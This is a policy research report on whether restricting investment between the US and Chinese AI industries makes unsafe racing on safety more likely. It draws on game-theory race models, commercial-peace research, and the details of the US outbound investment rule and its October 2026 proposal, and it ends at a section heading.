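# Does Financial Decoupling Between the US and Chinese AI Industries Raise the Risk of Unsafe Racing?

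## Financial decoupling, unsafe racing and the competing predictions

Financial decoupling is the reduction of investment and shareholding between two economies. The United States and China have both pushed their AI industries toward this by restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed widening its restrictions (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

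Unsafe racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if no rival could get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes much the same danger, in which companies or states hurry to win an advantage and release systems that are unsafe or prone to error.

Financial decoupling could make unsafe racing more likely by leaving fewer people with money in both industries, and so fewer with a reason to want neither to fail. It could instead make unsafe racing less likely, because governments would have fewer foreign shareholdings to seize or threaten, and rivals with less to fear from each other are freer to slow down. No study measures the effect directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects, such as wars between trading partners and ticket prices at airlines with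 the same shareholders.

### Why a rival makes caution expensive

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why a company might test less when it has competitors. Testing takes staff and time, and the delay can lose a company the advantages of being first, which include customers who find it a nuisance to switch and early access to scarce data, hardware and researchers. A company that was certain to be first would still test as much as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile, but when it has a close rival, each month of testing could also let that rival get ahead.

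To illustrate the trap, suppose an American and a Chinese company are about to finish similar systems. The first to release will earn 100 and the second 20. Each can spend six months on safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of releasing first. If only one skips the tests, it will release first. Each company that skips them also adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident so bad that neither earns anything.

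| Choice | American company expects | Chinese company expects | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Only the American company skips | 90 | 18 | 10% |
| Only the Chinese company skips | 18 | 90 | 10% |
| Both skip | 48 | 48 | 20% |

A company expects 30 more if it skips, whatever its rival does. So both skip, and each ends up with 48 instead of the 60 it could have had. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem.

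The table leaves out harm to the public. If an accident would cause outsiders a loss of 1,000, two companies that skip their tests impose an expected loss of 200 on people who had no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Lawsuits only partly correct the problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Skipping tests also endangers other developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this danger separately from the contest for first place and finds that each makes the other worse.

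A race to the bottom on safety is not inevitable. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the leader's research, and that the pressure to race fades when arriving first is worth little. Drug companies also value speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for failures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such penalties are harder to apply between countries, which is one reason to ask whether shareholding could have some of the same effect.

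### Kinds of financial tie

Cross-ownership means that a company, or its home country's investors, holds shares in a rival. Common ownership means that the same outside investors hold shares in several competing companies. Competition economists usually use "cross-ownership" only for firms that own shares in other firms, as a paper published by the OECD (2017) explains. The wider definition above suits a rivalry between countries, where the shareholder may be an American venture fund rather than an American AI company.

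Some US AI companies already have stakes in others. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) discusses Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's in Anthropic. Google develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so its stake in Anthropic is cross-ownership. A pension fund with shares in both Google and the Chinese developer Alibaba would be a common owner.

Shares also differ in how much control they give. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish financial interest, which is a claim on profits, from corporate control, which is a say in decisions. Passive shares give their owner only a claim on profits. Control is hard to measure because it depends on who owns the other shares. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, give the example of an investor with 49% of a company, who may be powerless if one other investor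 owns the remaining 51% but dominant if thousands of small shareholders do. Most empirical studies simply assume that control is proportional to the number of shares held.

A financial interest in a company affects what the shareholder wants, but the shareholder needs some control to change what the company does. American shares in a Chinese developer give the American shareholder a reason to favor restraint. They give the developer's managers such a reason only if the shares come with votes, a board seat or the prospect of more money. The American shareholder's preference also has little effect unless that shareholder can influence an American developer. For example, a retired teacher whose index fund includes Chinese technology shares has a financial interest in the rivalry but no way to act on it.

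Control does not always favour caution, either. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* raises the possibility that large investors dilute a developer's commitment to safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is more hopeful about sharing power, arguing that if several parties can jointly control one AI system, they have less reason to race for it. However, that proposal concerns control of the technology, and a shareholder can own a large share of a company without having any control over its models.

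Shareholding is also separate from trade and from dependence on chips. A sale can end when the buyer pays, whereas a share gives its owner a lasting stake in the other side's success. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in April 2025, divide technological decoupling into less collaboration, less dependence and diverging technical paths, and do not list shareholding. Policy on shareholding can also change separately. Congress wrote the limits on investment into law in December 2025, according to Wiseman and Tang, while Rendall and colleagues describe repeated loosening of the controls on advanced chips.

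The two ties also expose different parties. Advanced chips are a chokepoint, meaning that others cannot easily replace them and whoever controls them can deny access, so the supplier's government can threaten the buyer. With shares, the investor is exposed, because the valuable asset is in the country that received the money.

### Shares as a restraint

The case for keeping the shares begins with how much a firm values its rival's profits. Ederer and Tecu describe this as a weight from 0 to 1. At 0 the firm ignores the rival's profits, and at 1 it values them as much as its own, as if the two had merged.

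In the example, skipping the tests gains a company 30 and costs its rival 42, mostly because the rival loses its even chance of coming first and partly because an accident would ruin it too. If the company put a weight of 0.1 on its rival's profits, its gain of 30 would fall by 4.2. Losing would also hurt less. A careful company with a careless rival would expect 27, including its interest in the rival, instead of 18. The rival's success would be less costly to the company, and the rival's ruin would be more costly. Removing the shares would remove both effects.

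Askell and colleagues list conditions that help competitors cooperate, including having little to lose if the other side cheats and little to gain from cheating. They do not discuss shareholding, but a stake in a rival helps meet both conditions. Such a stake is a private version of a policy option in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agreement between companies to share benefits so that the winner does not take everything.

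A similar argument applies to governments. The commercial peace is the claim that trade and investment between states make armed conflict between them less likely. The simplest explanation is the opportunity-cost mechanism, in which states avoid conflict because it would destroy gains from trade and investment. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer's *Investing in the Peace* (2001) found the usual account of how commerce prevents conflict implausible, and extended the argument from trade to capital markets. It proposed a signalling mechanism instead, which *Observing the capitalist peace* (2014) examined in six cases. A government shows that it is serious by accepting economic losses before using force, and its opponent can then settle because it knows this. By extension, two governments with no investments left to sacrifice would have one less way to show resolve over AI, and might show it by building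 AI faster.

### Shares as a lever

The opposing argument is that governments can use the same holdings as coercive leverage, the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening or imposing economic loss. A foreign stake carries expropriation risk, the chance that a government seizes, freezes or voids the investor's claim. If a Chinese developer relies on American money, Washington can also threaten to order the investors out. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for coercion that exploits central points in economic networks.

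The argument then holds that each government fears the other could use the stakes against it. Officials come to see foreign investors as a security problem and press their own companies to become self-sufficient quickly, and safety work that slows the companies down loses support. Removing the stakes would end that threat, so the pressure to hurry should ease.

The closest evidence for the middle step of this argument concerns technology rather than finance. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman described European anxiety about relying on American AI companies when Washington might one day cut off access. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in the same discussion that American chip controls had slowed Chinese developers but given Beijing a stronger incentive to do without foreign suppliers. Dependence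 on foreign technology does seem to make governments want alternatives. But losing access to chips can stop a developer's work, while losing a shareholder may only make its next funding round more expensive, so the fear of losing shareholders could be much milder.

The last step is even weaker. A government that fears for its citizens' investments can tell them to sell without anyone changing their safety tests. Cutting financial ties may also cause alarm. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but could feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. If Washington uses that story to justify an investment ban, the ban might intensify the rivalry at first and reduce it only years later, if at all.

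### Weak stakes and useful leverage

Both arguments assume that investors' stakes are big enough to affect companies' decisions, and they may not be. In the two-company example, a company changes its choice only when it puts a weight of more than about 0.71 on its rival's profits. Real decisions are less all-or-nothing, and a smaller weight might lead to a few more weeks of testing, but a fund with 2% of a Chinese company and no influence over an American one is unlikely to achieve even that. The closest rival may also be in the same country. Chan sees a race among the American developers, which shares in a Chinese company would do nothing to slow.

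The other difficulty with the coercion argument is that leverage can also restrain a reckless rival. Suppose the Chinese company in the example intends to skip its tests, and its American investors, backed by Washington, refuse further money until it runs them. The threat is coercive, but it makes everyone safer. Gan finds that restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, and such a rule needs somebody with the power to enforce it. Decoupling would take that power away. So even if the coercion argument is right about leverage, losing that leverage could still raise the risk. That depends on whether governments would use it to demand safety or to gain ground, and a rival might not believe that safety was the aim.

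### War, arms build-up and corner-cutting

Research on the commercial peace does not directly test these predictions, because it measures military threats and fighting rather than weeks of safety testing. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a standard dataset in the field, records cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 270 such disputes and 14 wars. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* reports that trade lowers the probability and intensity of military conflict.

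An arms build-up is an increase in what each side builds or spends, and it can go on for decades without a war. A build-up in AI could be careful if safety budgets grew along with computing power. Cutting corners means doing less safety work on a system than one would without the rival, and a company can do that even when relations between governments are calm. These outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a war there might nearly halt AI development.

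The decision-makers also differ, since heads of government choose whether to threaten force, while company managers usually decide when a model is ready. Applying the commercial peace to AI safety therefore means assuming that hostility between governments makes managers hurry. That assumption has some support, since Rendall and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors. But it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

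### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Safety work after the shares go | Whose conduct should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares restrain their holders | Falls | Developers whose owners held shares in the rival | Developers with such owners test no more than others do |
| Stakes invite coercion | Rises, perhaps after a delay | Governments that feared seizure or pressure, and their developers | Governments rarely exploit stakes, or safety work does not respond when they do |
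| Stakes are too weak to matter | Stays the same | Nobody's | Safety work shifts after small or passive holdings change |
| Leverage restrains a reckless rival | Falls | The developer that foreign investors had held back | Nobody ever used the leverage to demand safety |

A fall in safety work after decoupling would fit two of these arguments, which differ on who would cut back. If American investors leave a Chinese developer and an American developer with the same owners starts to test less, then owning the Chinese shares had been restraining those investors. If the Chinese developer tests less, the investors had probably been restraining it. Either conclusion would also require ruling out changes in chip controls and domestic competition, which can alter the pace of development even when shareholdings don't change.

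## How far American and Chinese AI investment has been separated

New American venture investment in China fell steeply after 2021, and both governments have since moved to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. But the separation is far from complete, because American investors can generally keep the private stakes they bought before the restrictions began and can still buy publicly traded shares in Chinese AI companies.

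### Which investors and deals the American rule covers

The outbound investment rule is a US Treasury program that bans some American investments in Chinese technology and requires notice of others. It grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in August 2023, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the full text, justifies the rule partly by what American investors often bring a company besides money, including prestige, management advice and introductions to skilled workers and other investors. A Chinese AI startup backed by a famous California fund might recruit engineers more easily, even if the fund invested little.

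The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone in the United States. An American person or company that controls a foreign company, such as a fund in Shanghai, must report its investments where the rule requires notice and take all reasonable steps to prevent those that the rule bans. Americans who run foreign firms may not approve banned investments on the firms' behalf. A Singaporean fund with an American director can still make such an investment if the director stays out of the negotiations, the paperwork and the decision.

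Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, if it is organized under Chinese law, or if Chinese people or companies own at least half of it. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. The rule covers purchases of shares, joint ventures and new operations that an American company sets up in China. It also covers loans that give the lender a shareholder's rights, such as a share of the profits or the power to appoint directors, but not ordinary loans.

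Under the US outbound investment rule, no official approves or rejects individual deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) contrasts this with Washington's case-by-case review of foreign investment coming into the United States. American investors must find out for themselves whether a Chinese company's work falls under the ban. If they fail to make reasonable inquiries, Treasury can treat them as having known that it did. Where the rule requires only notice, investors can file it up to 30 days after completing the deal, so the requirement gives Treasury information without stopping or delaying the investment.

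### Which AI systems fall under the ban

The rule bans investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems designed exclusively for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It also bans investment in Chinese companies that train a system with more than 10^25 computational operations, or more than 10^24 if the system learns mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.

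Below those limits, the rule requires notice if the training took more than 10^23 operations. It also requires notice, however little computing power the training took, for some civilian uses: cybersecurity, digital forensics, the control of robots and penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses). An investment that would otherwise need only notice is illegal if the Chinese company is on certain US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

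The gap between the two main thresholds was wide enough to contain leading Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, reported that its 2025 model Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters at a time and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the main stage of training took about:

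6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is thirty times the notification threshold but less than a third of the threshold for a ban. Unless another part of the rule applied, such as the part on military use, an American fund could have bought shares in Moonshot and notified Treasury a month later.

The rule is also fairly lenient toward companies that only adapt another developer's model. A Chinese retailer that fine-tunes such a model strictly for internal use does not count as an AI developer for that reason alone, unless the use is sensitive, such as surveillance or robot control.

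### Listed shares and older stakes

The largest exception is for publicly traded shares, whether they trade on an exchange in any country or over the counter. Americans can also buy index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that own Chinese shares. Another exception lets an investor put up to $2 million into a private fund as a limited partner, who supplies money but does not manage the fund. Larger sums are allowed if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for deals the rule covers.

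Investors lose the exception for listed shares if they get more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. This condition caused some confusion because securities laws in some places automatically give large shareholders certain powers. Egan, Leiter and colleagues write in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that Treasury settled the matter in guidance of December 23, 2025. Investors can keep the exception if they have a right to nominate directors that similar shareholders also have, but not if they have a right to appoint a director. The guidance also confirmed that Americans may buy publicly traded American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company.

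The exceptions therefore apply to the investors with the least influence. If shareholding restrains unsafe racing at all, the rule blocks the investments most likely to do so, such as a venture fund's stake with a board seat.

Investors can keep their existing stakes because the rule applies to new acquisitions. A fund that bought 5% of a Chinese AI company in 2023 did not have to sell in 2025. It could also still convert a note into shares if it had acquired the note before January 2, 2025. But buying more shares in a private funding round could now require notice or be illegal.

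That restriction slowly shrinks old stakes. If the company issues one new share for every four that already exist and the fund may not buy any, the fund's 5% stake falls to 4%. A Chinese AI company that raises money every year could make its early American shareholders much less important within a few years, even if none of them sells a share.

### The law of December 2025 and the first fine

In 2018, Congress weakened or dropped proposals to restrict outbound investment, partly because of pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act put the program into law on December 18, 2025. It extends the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. Its provisions last seven years, and the law firm HSF Kramer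 suggests this limit may reflect a hope for friendlier relations by then.

The act gave Treasury until March 13, 2027 to issue new regulations and left the existing rule in force until then. Egan and colleagues expected little from the process, calling the act largely "a codification exercise." They also noted that the defense bill authorized up to $150 million for the program, while Treasury was then requesting less than $10 million and seven new staff.

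One provision of the act does apply to existing stakes. It requires American investors to sell their interests in companies that Treasury lists as part of China's military-industrial complex, within a period that Treasury will set. If Treasury added a large AI developer to the list, American shareholders would have to sell, including those who bought their shares on an exchange.

The rule's first penalty concerned a much smaller investment. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the organization behind Plug and Play Tech Center, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that Amidi was penalized for failing to notify Treasury. Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on October 7,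 according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

The fine was more than twice the size of the investment, so it probably got other investors' attention. However, it was for failing to file a notice on time. The investment in Noematrix required only that notice and would have been legal if Amidi had met the deadline.

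### The proposal of October 2026

Treasury published its draft of the new regulations on October 22, 2026, and it went much further than Egan and colleagues had expected. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the draft would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its use or computing power. The draft calls these "super intelligence systems," though they need not be smarter than people. *US Treasury moves to curb AI, chip and biotech deals in China* (Stan, 2026) traces the wording to a September 29 order in which President Donald Trump renamed AI. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a definition broad enough to include software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

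| American investment | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private stake in a developer that trains a system with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Private stake in a developer whose largest training run takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, with no sensitive use | Notice | Banned |
| Private stake in a developer of a smaller system for controlling robots | Notice | Banned |
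| Private stake in a developer of a smaller system with no sensitive use | No duty | Banned |
| Publicly traded shares with ordinary minority rights | Allowed | Allowed |

The table leaves out special cases, such as small investments. Wiseman and Tang reported for the Associated Press that the new rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would continue to exclude stock purchases. Amidi's investment in Noematrix would have been illegal under the draft because it exceeded that limit and Noematrix develops AI.

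Rhodium Group attributes the end of the computing thresholds to rapid technical progress, which makes it hard to identify an advanced model by any single number. Dropping the thresholds also makes the rule easier to follow, since investors no longer have to find out how much computing power a Chinese company used. But it greatly widens the ban, which would cover a private company that makes warehouse robots in Shenzhen as well as a frontier lab, though the two pose very different risks.

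The draft would also make it harder for a Chinese company to escape the rule by moving abroad. It would cover companies that a Chinese person or company can direct, by contract or otherwise, even without owning half of them. Coverage would also depend on where a company does most of its business, as well as on its official headquarters. Rhodium Group links this change to Treasury's difficulty in justifying its review of an American fund's investment in Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore.

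Another change would ban investments that otherwise need only notice if the Chinese company is on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies," known as the 1260H list. The Pentagon expanded the list to nearly 200 entities in June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report Quarterly National Security Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). The change would add little for AI developers, because the draft already bans private investment in all of them. It matters more for makers of ordinary chips, where the draft still allows some deals with notice.

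These changes are not yet law. Treasury is accepting comments on the draft until December 7, 2026, and could narrow it before issuing the final version. It released the draft even though, according to Wiseman and Tang, the two governments had recently extended a truce in their trade dispute into January. Rhodium Group sees the proposal as a sign that the Trump administration is willing to make only limited deals with Beijing on advanced technology.

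### China's limits on American money

Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Beijing reportedly does too. According to April 2026 press reports that relied on unnamed sources, Chinese authorities told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had official approval. Moonshot and StepFun are startups that develop large language models, and ByteDance is the parent company of TikTok and a major AI developer. Reports of private guidance are weaker evidence than a published regulation, and they do not show how much investment the guidance stopped.

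Beijing has also acted openly, putting new investment regulations into effect on June 1, 2026, and drafting a revised list of technologies subject to export limits in October. The list restricts what Chinese companies may transfer to foreigners. It does not directly address who may own their shares, but it could discourage investors who hope to use a Chinese company's technology elsewhere. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as building up its outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's, and sees this as a further strain on the truce.

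Chinese regulation could also make the American rule harder to follow. Faegre Drinker warns that foreign companies may face more scrutiny if they gather information in China to comply with another country's sanctions or export controls. Treasury expects American investors to ask a Chinese company what its AI systems are for and how it trained them. If Chinese officials become suspicious of those questions too, cautious investors may avoid even deals that both countries allow.

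Because both governments restrict these investments, the separation would be difficult to reverse. Even if Washington repealed its rule, Moonshot might still need Beijing's permission to accept an American fund's money. The Chinese guidance, if the reports are accurate, could also bear on the argument that foreign stakes invite coercion. Beijing may have wanted to deny Washington leverage over China's most promising AI companies. It may equally have wanted to keep their technology and profits at home, and the guidance alone is not enough to determine which.

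### Chinese money in American companies

Washington screens investment in the other direction through an older body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Most CFIUS cases are mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign investor control, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2018 law strengthened the committee's powers over investments in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

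A CFIUS review can lead to an order forcing a buyer to give up a company it already owns, which makes it more drastic than the outbound investment rule. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a Chinese company to give up a California business that sold video communications equipment and software to commercial and government customers. The government sued to enforce the order in February 2026, the first such lawsuit according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report Quarterly National Security Briefing* (2026). A Chinese investor considering a stake in an American AI company would have to take into account the possibility of a similar order.

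Washington has grown more suspicious of some foreign investors, but not all. In its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Treasury sought comments on the program and on ways to streamline foreign investment reviews.

Some American AI companies have set their own restrictions. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop selling its services to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore lose access to Anthropic's models. The policy does not stop anyone from buying shares, but it gives businesses that want to use those models a reason to avoid Chinese majority ownership.

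Technical ties can remain after financial ones end. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. An American startup could build its whole product on such a model without owning a stake in the developer or paying it. Widespread use of Chinese models in the United States would therefore not replace the lost shareholdings.

### How much American money has left

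American investors were once prominent in Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong counted their investments for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023). Between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, about 17% of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of the money that Chinese AI companies raised in the period.

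The 37% probably overstates the American contribution. Investors from several countries often join the same deal, and the $40.2 billion includes what all of them paid. If an American fund contributed $10 million to a $100 million round, the figure would include the whole $100 million. CSET's figures are therefore a better guide to how often Americans invested than to how much they invested.

Just after the period that CSET studied, American venture investment in China fell by about 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data that Reuters published in August 2023. These figures include startups of every kind, so AI investment may have fallen somewhat less or more than the total.

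The notices investors file under the U.S. Department of the Treasury's outbound investment rule are a more recent indication. When Treasury wrote the rule, it estimated that investors would file 318 notices a year. *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that Treasury received about 100 in roughly 21 months, or about 57 a year, which is less than a fifth of the estimate. That count includes investments in chip companies as well as AI companies.

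The shortfall does not prove that investment collapsed again after the rule took effect. The original estimate, an assumption made to calculate paperwork costs, may have been too high. Some investors may have failed to file, as Amidi did, and Treasury mentions monitoring deals that investors had not reported. Investors also do not file notices for listed shares or other exempt purchases. Still, about 100 notices in 21 months suggest that private American investment in these industries has continued on a modest scale.

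### What Americans still own

ByteDance is probably the most important private Chinese company in which Americans still have large stakes. In March 2023, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress that global institutional investors owned about 60% of ByteDance, its founder about 20%, and its employees about 20%. Chew named the American firms Carlyle, General Atlantic and Susquehanna among the institutional investors. The 60% also includes investors from other countries, so it is an upper limit on what American institutions owned at the time.

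Americans can also buy shares in China's large listed technology companies. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, trades in New York and Hong Kong. Tencent, another AI developer, trades in Hong Kong. Many international index funds include both companies, so Americans saving for retirement may own a little of each without having chosen to.

The newer AI model developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List a year earlier, so the outbound investment rule would ban an American fund from buying a private stake in a company like it. But the rule exempts publicly traded shares, even those of companies on that list. Once Zhipu went public, the rule no longer prevented Americans from buying its shares on the exchange, as long as they did not obtain special rights.

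Stock market listings could therefore partly undo the separation. As more Chinese AI companies go public, Americans may own more of the industry but have less influence over it. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the exceptions for passive investment might help China develop technology with military uses.

The remaining ties are mostly the weaker ones. American funds' shares in listed companies such as Alibaba usually carry few rights beyond an ordinary vote. ByteDance's early investors may have more influence, though new funding rounds can dilute it. American investors who invest in private Chinese AI companies and advise their managers are becoming rare, and the October proposal would largely stop new investments of this kind.

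### When the separation happened

Most of the recorded fall in American venture investment in China came before the government restricted it. The PitchBook figures show the drop in 2022, a year before Biden's executive order and more than two years before the outbound investment rule took effect. Investors may have been anticipating restrictions, since Congress had been debating them for years. They may also have been reacting to China's slowing economy and to Beijing's campaign against its own technology companies, which had made Chinese startups riskier. The rule probably made the decline harder to reverse.

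This order of events makes it harder to measure how decoupling affects safety. A study comparing AI companies' safety work before and after January 2025 would miss the period when investment fell most. Comparing the years before and after 2022 would include that period, but much else changed at the same time. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off intense competition among developers in both countries. If companies spent less time on safety tests in 2023, the loss of shared investors would be only one possible reason, and probably not the most important.

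## What theory predicts when AI rivals own shares in each other

Formal models can isolate the effect of shareholding because a modeler can change who owns what and hold everything else constant. In models of AI races, companies that own part of each other have less reason to hurry. But small stakes reduce the incentive only slightly, and even less if governments might void the shares or if the winner's main reward is military power. The numbers in the models are mostly illustrative, so the models are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

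### Safety, capability and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

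Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. If winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team regards the two as equally bad.

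Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to earn. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. Overtaking pays when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader cannot safely go above that level:

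leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster is 80% likely. The leader could still win with a safety level of 0.4 if enmity were 0.5, or with complete safety if enmity were 0.2 or less.

The danger also depends on how many teams compete, because with more teams the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. Bova and colleagues give a formula for the average risk when capabilities are random. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 61% with four. Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk to 23%.

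### Why a stake acts like lower enmity

A company that owns part of the winner loses less when it is beaten. Armstrong and colleagues did not model shareholding, but a short new calculation can add it. Let two companies each own a share σ of the other. The winner gives up σ of its prize and receives σ of whatever the loser earns, while the loser does the reverse. The two companies then behave as if their enmity were:

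e(1 − 2σ)/(1 − σe)

The table applies this to the example above, with a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1.

| Each company's stake in the other | Effective enmity | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The first 10% of cross-ownership does little to make the race safer. The safety gains become large only as the companies approach equal ownership of each other, when it hardly matters to either which one wins.

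The calculation treats enmity as purely financial. Owning shares in a rival would not reduce any enmity that comes from ideology or from fear of what the rival would do with its AI.

Bova and colleagues used the same model to study another way of sharing profits, the windfall clause, under which AI companies would pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The pledge's effect depends on the companies' view of those causes, called "donation enmity" in the model and again scored on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. If companies pledge a fraction τ of their winnings and their donation enmity is d, the pledge multiplies their enmity toward each other by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With half the winnings pledged and a donation enmity of 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31.

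The pledge can benefit the companies too. In an example with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, Bova and colleagues found that both would gain from pledging everything if their donation enmity was at most about 0.4. The winner would keep less, but a disaster, which would leave it with nothing, would become much less likely. Companies also had more reason to join the pledge when the race was more dangerous.

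Cross-ownership differs from a windfall clause in that the money goes to the rival's shareholders, and the claim is existing property rather than a promise about the future. But both depend on the winner paying. Bova and colleagues note the worry that a company with an enormous windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge.

### Two complications

Buying a stake in a rival can make the race closer, because a company that sells new shares can spend the money on chips and researchers. Suppose the runner-up in the example raises enough this way to cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1. Mutual stakes of 25% reduce enmity, which raises safety, but the smaller lead lowers safety by more. The leader's safety level falls to 0.15, compared with the 0.2 it would have chosen with no stakes.

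This problem applies mainly to new money for a company that is behind, because an investor who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. On this model, the American outbound investment rule could make the race safer by keeping new money from Chinese developers that are behind, even though it also keeps out the most influential investors.

The other complication is that fear of catastrophe may do little to slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies decide when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each may launch before the expected profits justify the danger, because waiting could let the other go first. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not delay the launch, because a company would suffer the same harm from it whether it led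 or followed.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) restates this model with formulas that give the follower part of the value. For example, a launch might cost 10 and have an 80% chance of being safe, with a loss of 100 if it is not. If the follower gets nothing, companies race once AGI is worth 12.5, although launching is not worth the risk until AGI is worth 37.5. If the follower gets 25%, these thresholds rise to 25 and 50. At 40%, both thresholds are 62.5, so companies no longer launch too early.

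When the winner would otherwise take everything, a 40% cross-holding gives the follower 40% of the prize. So this model leads to the same conclusion as the table of safety levels. Sharing the prize slows the race, but ending the incentive to take reckless risks requires a nearly equal split.

### The hurdle in Gan's model

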